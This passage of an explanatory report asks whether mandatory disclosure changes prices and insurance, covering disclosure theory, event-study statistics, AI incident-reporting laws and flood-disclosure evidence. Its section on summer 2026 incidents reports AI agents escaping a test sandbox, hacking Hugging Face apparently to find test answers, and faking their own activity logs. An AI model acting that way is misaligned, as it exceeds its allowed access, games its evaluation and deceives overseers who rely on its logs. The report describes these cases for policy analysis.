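# Does Mandatory Disclosure of AI Incidents and Risk Evaluations Change How Markets and Insurers Behave?

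## How is required risk information supposed to change prices and insurance?

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to buyers, investors, a regulator or the public. The United States Congress required accurate food labels in 1906, after journalists described filthy meatpacking plants. After the stock market crash of 1929, it made companies that sell shares to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities. Unlike a safety standard or a tax, a disclosure law does not directly restrict or tax the hazard. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) argues that a standard or a tax sends the firm an unambiguous signal, while a disclosure rule can work only through what readers of the information decide to do. The question is whether those decisions change the price of a house or a share, or the price or terms of an insurance policy.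 The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because laws oblige developers to report safety incidents and publish risk evaluations, partly in the hope that investors, customers and insurers will act on them.

### The chain from report to price

For a required report to change a price, five conditions must hold together:

1. The discloser finds the risk and reports it.
2. The user sees the report before agreeing to the contract.
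3. The user believes the report.
4. The user did not already know what it contains.
5. The user bears some of the loss if the risk comes true.

Required disclosure can fail to change prices or insurance for several common reasons. A firm that never tested for a defect has nothing to report about it. A house buyer who receives the flood disclosure form at closing agreed the price weeks earlier. Readers discount a report if nobody audits it and there is no penalty for false statements. An insurer with its own flood maps learns nothing from the seller's form. A buyer whose losses will be covered by a government programme, or a shareholder in a firm whose accidents hurt only outsiders, can believe the report and still reasonably pay the same price.

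A mandate can also fail to change prices even when each of the five conditions is likely to hold, because all of them must hold together. As a hypothetical example, if each condition held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about one case in three.

An insurer starts from expected loss, the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. A policy with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim has an expected loss of $100,000, before expenses and profit. If a report persuades the insurer that the chance is 2%, the expected loss doubles to $200,000. Instead of doubling the premium, the insurer can cap the payout, add an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover) or decline the customer, so a study that looks only at premiums may miss the reaction. Investors similarly subtract from a share's value the part of the expected loss that the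 company itself will pay, and home buyers subtract the cost of repairs they expect to pay for. Economists often use house prices to estimate what a hazard costs people. Pope points out in *Do Seller Disclosures Affect Property Values?* that this method requires households to be fully informed, and that buyers often know less than sellers.

### Why sellers might disclose without a law

One objection to a mandate is that it is redundant, because sellers will volunteer the information. Suppose the quality of a good is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across sellers, buyers pay one dollar per unit of expected quality, and each seller knows her own good's quality, can prove it at no cost and cannot lie. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect a quality of 50 and pay $50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving her good's quality. Once those sellers disclose, buyers know that the remaining goods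 are between 0 and 50 and pay a silent seller only $25, which gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose too. The price paid to silent sellers then drops to $12.50, then to $6.25, and after ten rounds to about five cents. Eventually, every seller gains by disclosing except one whose good is worthless. Economists call this process unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the result without any rounds. His seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples and says that it contains at least six. A rational buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Grossman proved this for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, where one would most expect concealment. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled the same encounter as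 a game between a salesman and a buyer. He showed that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase because the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, provided the buyer cannot commit in advance to ignoring a relevant report.

Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing. He added that a broad law could do harm. Some bad events will follow any sale, and buyers can then sue over whatever the seller left out. Sellers who anticipate these suits disclose so much that the disclosures are too noisy to reveal quality. Still, he told readers to treat the conclusion "with extreme caution", since the theorem fails once disclosure is costly.

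Suppose proving quality costs $10 in the example above. A seller of quality *q* who discloses then keeps *q* − 10. If every seller below some threshold stays silent, buyers pay those sellers their average quality, which is half the threshold. The seller at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when *q* − 10 = *q*/2, which gives *q* = 20. The bottom fifth of the market therefore never discloses, and buyers pay $10 for goods worth anything from nothing to $20. A lawsuit prompted by the disclosure, or a trade secret revealed to competitors, has the same effect as a laboratory fee.

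Sellers' ignorance hinders unraveling more than the cost of disclosure does. Milgrom's model supposes that a buyer can verify even the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Unraveling stops when buyers are unsure whether the seller has the information at all, the case studied in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*. Suppose that only half the sellers know their quality and that buyers cannot tell which half. The silent sellers now include both ignorant sellers, whose goods are worth $50 on average, and informed sellers hiding low quality. Buyers pay about $41 for a silent seller's good, because informed sellers whose goods are worth less than that keep quiet and the goods of all silent sellers together are worth $41 on average.

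If a law compels sellers to reveal what they know, the only silent sellers left are those who don't know their product's value, so buyers value a silent seller's product at $50. But the law also weakens the incentive to test. When disclosure was voluntary, a seller who tested could publish a good result and hide a bad one, and so received about $59 on average, compared with $41 for a seller who never tested. Under the mandate both average $50, so a seller who pays for a test gains nothing from it unless the result helps her improve the product. A duty to publish results therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test, or it rewards sellers for not testing.

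Two further assumptions are that buyers can absorb all the facts and that they know what to ask. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports exactly that many, choosing the most favourable. The buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst fact she heard, but she never learns how bad they are. Grossman acknowledged that a mandate seems to help where buyers have no idea what to ask. A house, for example, can have so many possible defects that it would be absurd for the seller to certify the absence of each, and much cheaper for the law to require him to disclose the ones he knows about.

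Grossman's paper also considers sellers who insure buyers through warranties. Where quality is too costly to describe or check, a seller can instead promise to pay if the product breaks down, and buyers can infer lower quality from a seller who offers less than full cover. Grossman was surprised that such warranties were not more common, and observed that people often buy cover from someone else, as when they buy theft insurance from a company that didn't make their burglar alarm. Outside cover can serve the same purpose only if the insurer knows the quality of each seller and charges accordingly, which Grossman thought rare. Otherwise, the insurer faces the problem Milgrom recalled from earlier models of insurance, in which each customer knows his own chance of loss, the insurer does not, and the people most likely to suffer a loss buy the fullest cover. Required disclosure is one way to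 give insurers the information they lack.

### The dispute over whether mandates work

Mandates may fail in practice despite the theoretical case for them. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, and surveyed the empirical literature on whether such rules inform people or improve their decisions. They concluded that the rules chronically and inevitably fail, because success requires lawmakers to choose the right facts, firms to assemble and present them properly, and readers to notice, understand and use them. Many readers do not want to use the information to make decisions themselves. In one study the paper cites, medical patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information and 33 on wanting to make their own decisions.

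They also argued that mandatory disclosure causes harm. Required facts crowd out more useful ones. The cost of compiling them is largely fixed, so it burdens small firms most. A firm that has formally disclosed an oppressive contract term may find the term easier to defend in court, and lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may feel excused from taking stronger measures. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) made the strongest version of the argument, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, a review in The Regulatory Review, replied that this claim goes too far and overlooks many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

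Fung and his co-authors start from much the same chain of events but are more hopeful. They describe a cycle in which users notice new information and act on it, and firms notice the response and change in turn. They argue that information must be accurate and relevant, and must also reach users when and where they already make the decision, in a form that fits how they make it. The users' response has to reach managers in the same way. Their model case is Los Angeles County, which adopted a rule in 1997 requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

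They compare this with the reporting of medical errors. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others, so information about errors could have helped patients choose. But state reporting systems had little effect. It can take an expert investigation to tell an error from an unlucky outcome, few people are present when an error happens, and patients choose hospitals on the advice of doctors and relatives, often in a hurry and within the limits of their insurance.

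The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies and described such policies as often ineffective or counterproductive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that the Los Angeles grades were a success, based on the same study that Fung and colleagues cite, and they grant that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. The two sides still disagree about how often a rule can meet the conditions, which likely depends on who is reading. Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns borrowers, patients and shoppers who face an unfamiliar decision once. Underwriters and fund managers read disclosures regularly as part of their jobs, so the points about overload and reluctance apply less to them.

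Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that mandates help expert intermediaries much, because experts can and do get the information anyway. Fung and his co-authors deny that this is generally true. Journalists, consumer groups and competitors do uncover some information, but no private party can compel a firm to disclose. Whether experts can already get the information seems to be the central question for investors and insurers, and it can be tested by checking whether prices move when the required reports arrive. Prices should stay the same if professionals had already taken the risk into account, but change if they had been unable to learn about it.

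### Two ways to measure a reaction

Researchers rely on two methods. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that a law affects with the change in a similar group that it does not affect, over the same period:

Effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

Suppose that houses in a flood zone sold for $200,000 on average before a disclosure law and $206,000 after it, while similar houses just outside the zone went from $200,000 to $214,000. The estimated effect of the law is $6,000 − $14,000, or −$8,000, even though prices in the zone rose. The subtraction removes the effect of whatever moved both groups' prices, such as a fall in mortgage rates, but not of anything else that affected only the flood zone in those years, most obviously a flood. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that prices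 in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Nobody can observe this directly, but similar movements over several earlier years make it more credible.

An event study does the corresponding job for shares, day by day. The researcher first estimates how a company's share usually moves with the market, over some months before the event, from the market model:

R(t) = a + b × M(t) + e(t)

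Here R(t) is the return on the share on day t, M(t) is the return on the whole market, a and b are constants that the researcher estimates, and e(t) is what the market leaves unexplained. The abnormal return on a day around the event is the actual return less the predicted one:

AR(t) = R(t) − [a + b × M(t)]

If a is zero and b is 1.5, and the share falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, the predicted return is −1.5% and the abnormal return is −2.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over a short window, commonly the day before the event, the day itself and the day after. An event study tests whether the average cumulative abnormal return over many events differs from zero.

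The weakness of the method is noise. Take a share whose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day. If the days are independent, the standard deviation over three days is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%. A single event then has to produce a fall of nearly 7% before the usual 5% test can tell it from an ordinary three days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average fall of *d*, a study needs about

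n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 3.46% ÷ d]²

events, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level (two-sided) and 0.84 from the 80% power. For an average fall of 1%, that makes about 94 independent events. The same formula gives the smallest average fall that a sample of a given size can reliably detect:

| Number of independent events | Smallest average fall detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% |
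| 5 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 25 | 1.9% |
| 94 | 1.0% |
| 377 | 0.5% |

Lengthening the window from three days to ten, to catch investors who read slowly, raises the number of events needed from 94 to about 314.

It also matters whether the events are independent. Share prices of companies in one industry move together, so their events provide partly overlapping information. If the abnormal returns of 94 events had an average correlation of only 0.05, they would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Volatility may also rise around the event itself, in which case the calm months beforehand understate the noise. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, show how these two problems can affect a finding. They collected newswire reports of cyber incidents at North American listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal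 return of about −0.89% over three days. With ordinary standard errors, the result was significant well below the 1% level. Once they corrected for correlation between events and for the extra volatility, the estimate for the whole sample still showed a loss but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

### What it means when no price moves

A small sample is the first thing to rule out when a study reports no reaction. Ten events with an average abnormal return of zero are still compatible with a true fall of 2%. If a large sample gives a precise estimate of zero, users may have ignored the information, they may have already known it, or it may have been immaterial, meaning too unimportant for a reasonable investor to want to know. The first explanation suggests that the disclosure was badly designed, the second that it was superfluous, and the third that the risk does users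 little or no harm, however much it harms other people.

If users ignored a report, the price should fall later, when the loss it described occurs or when someone republishes the same facts in a form that people notice. A delayed fall is hard to reconcile with the view that the price already reflected the information.

If users already knew the risks, risky and safe assets should have sold at different prices before the duty took effect. If they knew only part of the information, some of the price change comes before publication. For example, if traders see a 70% chance of a report that would take 5% off a share's price, the price falls 3.5% before publication, leaving only 1.5% to measure afterward. When buyers are already suspicious of silent sellers, the average price may not change at all. In the example where proof costs $10, silent goods of every quality from 0 to 20 sell for $10. Mandatory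 disclosure raises the price of a good worth $15 by $5 and lowers the price of a good worth $5 by the same amount, so the average stays the same. A study therefore has to separate good news from bad before averaging the price changes.

An incident that will cost $200 million is serious by most standards, but it is immaterial to a company worth $400 billion because it equals only 0.05% of the value of the shares. By the formula above, detecting a fall of that size would take about 38,000 independent events. No event study of a large company can distinguish such a loss from zero, and investors may have read the report carefully even if they leave the price unchanged.

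## What must AI developers disclose, and who can see it?

Investors and insurers can react only to reports they can read. AI laws in force in December 2026 give them access to part of what developers know. The public can usually read a summary of a developer's capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. Incident reports mostly go to government offices that keep them confidential.

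### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places further duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

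A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), and death or bodily injury results.
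2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Falls in share prices do not count towards the $1 billion. A developer does not have to report a theft of its model's weights unless someone is hurt. The law's whistleblower section defines critical safety incidents more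 broadly, and also includes thefts of weights that cause property damage.

The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. SB 53 exempts the report from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law gives investors and insurers no access.

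Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are also confidential, so outsiders learn least about models that a developer has not yet released.

The legislature said it kept the reports secret because releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Secrecy may also make developers more candid, since published reports invite lawsuits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence to inform future policy. Confidential reports can serve that purpose even if investors never see them.

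But secrecy prevents unraveling, because an investor who hears nothing from an AI developer can't tell whether the developer had no incident, had one below the reporting threshold, or reported one in confidence.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. No regulator appears to have published a summary or a count of AI incident reports by December 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the reporting portal but gives no figures.

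SB 53 makes more information public about evaluations. Whenever a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

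SB 53 requires developers to publish test results, but it requires the testing itself only indirectly. Each developer writes a framework that determines which assessments it must carry out, and the law requires it to publish a summary of them. A developer that promises fewer tests will therefore have fewer results to publish. The law does not require an outside auditor to check the results, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

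Large developers that break these rules face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large". The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so this law sets no fine for them if they fail to report an incident.

Outsiders have already used the published documents to check a developer's conduct against its promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread its framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the disputed extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods,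 and it believed this model lacked that ability. An investor reading the same documents could have learned about the dispute, but would have had to guess which interpretation a court would accept.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers of frontier models. They will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also announced that a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services will issue annual reports. The department also supervises insurers in New York, but this does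 not by itself give them access to incident reports.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party safety audits of AI developers, as KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits will take place annually from 2028 and could make developers' safety claims more credible. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can comply by disclosing that no outside evaluator took part. How useful the audits are to investors and insurers will depend on how much of the findings they can read. Learning only that every developer passed would not help an underwriter charge a careful developer less than a careless one.

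### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers models trained with less computation than SB 53 requires. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

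The maximum fine is also much larger. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice, which replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. These requirements partly create a duty to find incidents,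 which SB 53 lacks.

European reports should also be more useful to an underwriter than Californian ones. They cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the corrective actions, which would help the underwriter judge whether the same loss is likely to recur. But Article 78 of the act requires authorities to protect confidential information such as trade secrets, and Article 55 does not require them to publish the reports. Under the code, signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, but they publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

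The act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 73 requires their providers to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or within ten days after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports would interest insurers of ordinary businesses that use AI, but they too go to authorities rather than to insurers. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

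### What securities law adds

Of the disclosure rules covered here, only US securities law exists to inform investors. It applies mainly to companies whose shares the public can buy, and none of its required disclosures is specific to AI. A listed company's annual report must include risk factors, a section on what could harm the investment. A company that offers shares to the public must include the same section in its prospectus, as Anthropic had to do.

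A listed company must also file a current report on Form 8-K after certain events, usually within four business days. The list of events includes bankruptcy, a change of auditor and, since 2023, a material cyberattack on the company's own systems. The list has no item for an attack by the company's AI agents on somebody else. The company can report such an attack voluntarily under "other events", and may have to disclose it if leaving it out would make the company's other statements misleading.

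Securities law and SB 53 also use different tests of importance. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and causes $1.1 billion of damage to other people's property. The developer must report this to California. But if the developer is worth $1 trillion, paying for all the damage would cost only 0.11% of the value of its shares. Investors might still find the incident material because of what it implies about future lawsuits or regulation. A harmless escape from a test environment could matter a great deal to investors if it persuaded a large customer to leave, even if the developer didn't have to report it to California.

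OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in the summer of 2026, so it did not have to file these periodic and current reports. Private investors could ask for its incident records before investing, but what they learned would not necessarily reach anyone else.

### Voluntary disclosures and the White House accord

Developers also publish information that no law requires. Many release a system card with each major model, describing the model's evaluation results and safeguards. They did so before SB 53, and the law now accepts a system card as the required transparency report. The card must summarise the risk assessments and their results, but scores on individual tests, examples of dangerous behaviour and details of experiments are mostly voluntary. A developer can therefore give more detail about good results than bad ones, as long as the card as a whole is not materially misleading.

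President Trump and executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an even weaker accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, reported that it was a "statement of principles" under which the companies would voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". No one can enforce the accord in court, and investors would learn something from these controls only if the companies chose to publish evidence of how well they worked.

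### How the incidents of summer 2026 became known

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

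Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). State attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI did not know about the escape until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would therefore not have made OpenAI notice the escape sooner.

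California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. LawAI concluded in a legal commentary that only the category for models that deceive their developers could still apply, and doubted that the incident met all of its conditions.

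There was some evidence of deception, since Mission Local, citing a report by the research nonprofit METR, wrote that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The test measured skill at exploiting software flaws, so it was apparently not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. It is harder to judge whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that judgement first, and if it filed a report, outsiders would not normally see it.

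Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar breakouts within days, although none of these incidents triggered a reporting duty under California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It is harder to tell whether any of the companies filed a report in Europe, because such a report would be confidential. The gap in California's law led Governor Newsom to ask agencies for proposals on reporting loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

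Voluntary disclosure was fast, but it may have been incomplete. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. If those figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

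The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents" and of answering subpoenas mostly with already public material, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified.

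The public therefore learned of the figure of 80, and of allegations that would interest an underwriter, through an investigation and a lawsuit rather than SB 53's reporting system. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected another agent's escape within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

### Who can read each disclosure

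The table shows who can read each disclosure without the developer's permission.

| Disclosure | Regulator | Public | Investor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 53 annual incident summary, from 2027 | Yes | Anonymized totals | Anonymized totals | Anonymized totals |
| SB 53 framework and transparency report | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
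| RAISE Act incident report, from 2027 | Yes | No routine publication | No routine access | No routine access |
| EU serious-incident report | Yes | No routine publication | No routine access | No routine access |
| EU code's report on a model's risks | Yes | Summary, where necessary | Summary, where necessary | Summary, where necessary |
| Risk factors and current reports of listed companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
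| Voluntary system-card details and incident statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Frameworks, transparency reports, securities filings and voluntary statements could affect share prices and insurance premiums, because investors and insurers can read them and know which company they concern. A confidential incident report can affect a share price only indirectly, for example if it leaks or leads to a public investigation.

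SB 53 restricts what people can obtain from the government, but it does not stop a developer from giving its reports to an insurer. An insurer can therefore demand the reports before it agrees to cover the developer. This doesn't help an insurer that covers a business using the model, or a company the model attacks, such as Hugging Face, because those customers may never have seen the reports either.

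California's annual summary could change what insurers charge AI developers as a group, but not how much they charge one developer relative to another. Suppose it shows five incidents among five developers, and each incident cost $10 million. An insurer that expects the next year to be similar would estimate a loss of $10 million per developer. If one developer had all five incidents, its expected loss would be $50 million, and the other four would be paying for its risk. The first summary could show no incidents for 2026, despite the breach of Hugging Face, if developers reported only what Cal OES considered reportable.

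## Do house prices fall when sellers must disclose flood risk?

The AI laws are too new to show whether required reports change prices. But many US states began requiring house sellers to disclose flood risk in the 1990s, and researchers have compared sale prices before and after the requirements took effect.

### What full pricing would look like

Take a $400,000 house with a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $80,000 of uninsured damage. The expected loss is $800 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of $800 every year is worth $800 ÷ 0.05 = $16,000 today, so a fully informed buyer should pay 4% less than for the same house on safe ground. In general,

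Full discount = (p × L) ÷ (r × V)

where p is the yearly chance of a flood, L is the uninsured loss, r is the discount rate and V is the price of the same house without the risk. The choice of discount rate matters a good deal. At 3% the full discount is 6.7%, and at 7% it is 2.9%.

A disclosure law should lower prices by the full discount only if buyers previously thought there was no risk. If they had assumed a 0.5% chance of a flood, half the discount was already in the price, and the law should lower prices by only the other 2%.

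Insurance replaces the uncertain loss with a premium. Most flood cover for American homes comes from the federal National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP). Buyers with federally backed mortgages must have flood insurance if the house is in the 100-year zone, the area that official maps mark as having at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. If full cover costs $800 a year, the discount is still 4%. If a subsidised policy costs $400, the discount is only 2%, and taxpayers bear the rest of the expected loss. Lee (2021), in *Adaptation to Natural Disasters by Better Information*, models this effect and adds the losses that no policy covers, such as the trouble of being flooded and any damage above the NFIP's limit of $250,000 for a house. Buyers should subtract these losses from what they offer, whether or not they are insured.

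Disaster aid works like free insurance. If the government pays a quarter of the damage, the uninsured loss drops to $60,000 and the discount to 3%. A mortgage can also pass part of the loss to the lender. A buyer with $20,000 of equity might stop paying and give up the house after an $80,000 uninsured loss if the lender cannot pursue her for the remaining debt. Her expected loss is then about $200 a year instead of $800, though it grows as she pays off the loan. *The impact of 2019 changes to Texas' flood disclosure requirements* (McClain and Mota, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that owners of homes damaged by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 were more likely to fall behind on their mortgages.

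Hino and Burke (2020), in *Does Information About Climate Risk Affect Property Values?*, built a benchmark from actual National Flood Insurance Program premiums. They used premiums for houses insured for the full value of the building with the smallest deductible, so that the premium would reflect nearly all the expected damage. The present value of those premiums was 5.1% to 10.7% of the home's value, depending on the discount rate, and 6.9% at a rate of 5%. The houses they chose had no basement, stood at or above the expected flood level and were not exposed to waves, so other houses in the zone would cost more to insure without a subsidy.

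### The first disclosure laws

In North Carolina, houses in flood zones sold for about as much as comparable houses elsewhere until the state legislature required sellers to disclose the flood zone. They then lost an average of 4% of their value, according to Virginia Tech's (2007) account of Pope's research. Official flood maps had been public long before the requirement, but evidently too few buyers had learned of the risk from them to affect prices.

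Pope compared houses in the 100-year zone with similar houses nearby in the 500-year zone, where the yearly chance of a flood is between 0.2% and 1% and the law required no disclosure. Nearby houses share schools, employers and much else that affects prices, so the comparison is more credible than one between distant towns. But it covers one state, from a year before the law to a year after it, so it can't show whether the discount lasted. Buyers who avoided the 100-year zone may also have bid up houses just outside it, in which case the gap overstates how far prices in the zone fell.

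A companion study of airport noise found that prices fell after disclosure even though buyers already knew part of the risk. Homes near Raleigh-Durham International Airport already sold for 4% less than comparable homes in Raleigh. A year after the city required sellers to disclose the noise, prices for homes near the airport had dropped another 3%. Buyers can hear aircraft without a disclosure form, but they may not know how often planes pass or how late at night.

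California's disclosure law was also followed by a discount of about 4% on homes in flood zones. This estimate comes from a literature review in *Disclosure Dilemmas* (Doerner, Seiler and Suandi, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the large government-backed mortgage companies.

House prices in one state can change for many reasons in the year a law takes effect. Lee reduced this problem by studying 27 states that introduced disclosure forms between 1992 and 2003, each with a question about flooding. State courts had begun to hold estate agents liable for defects they failed to mention, and the agents' national association promoted the forms to shift that liability to sellers. The timing therefore had little to do with floods. Lee measured how prices inside the 100-year flood zone changed relative to prices outside it, and compared states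 that had adopted the forms with states that had not.

House prices again fell by 4%, or $13,151 in 2020 dollars for the average house in the zone. The vacancy rate there rose by two percentage points. Median income fell by 6%, which suggests that lower prices drew in poorer households. *The price and distributional impact of flood risk disclosure* describes a similar movement of lower-income buyers after listing websites began to show flood scores, and reports a 3.3% discount on homes labelled "extreme" risk.

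### Fewer people in the way of floods

A lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer, as Lee points out, but society gains if floods damage less property. In *Adapting to Natural Disasters through Better Information* (2025), a later version of the same project, Lee estimated that disclosure cut a community's yearly probability of any flood damage by 2.7 percentage points, or 38%, from a baseline of 7.1%. Lee compared floods of similar size, measured from river gauges, in states that already had the requirement and states that adopted it later.

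The 38% is relative to states that had not yet adopted the requirement, where the probability of damage from a given flood rose substantially over time. In the disclosing states it stayed almost flat, seemingly because fewer people moved into the flood zone. Near the zone's boundary, the population of inhabited census blocks inside it fell by 7% relative to blocks outside. The average number of people and houses in the zone hardly changed, so disclosure apparently led newcomers to settle elsewhere and limited new building, without persuading existing residents to leave.

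Lee found no fall in population or damage in five other states whose disclosure forms covered house defects but had no question about floods. Disclosure forms in general, or the politics behind them, are therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

The evidence that disclosure reduced damage is promising, but the 38% estimate is imprecise. The standard error of 1.3 points gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.2 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three-quarters of the baseline. The damage records also miss uninsured homes because they come from flood insurance adjusters, and about a third of communities had no flood policies in 1995.

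### What happens when buyers already know

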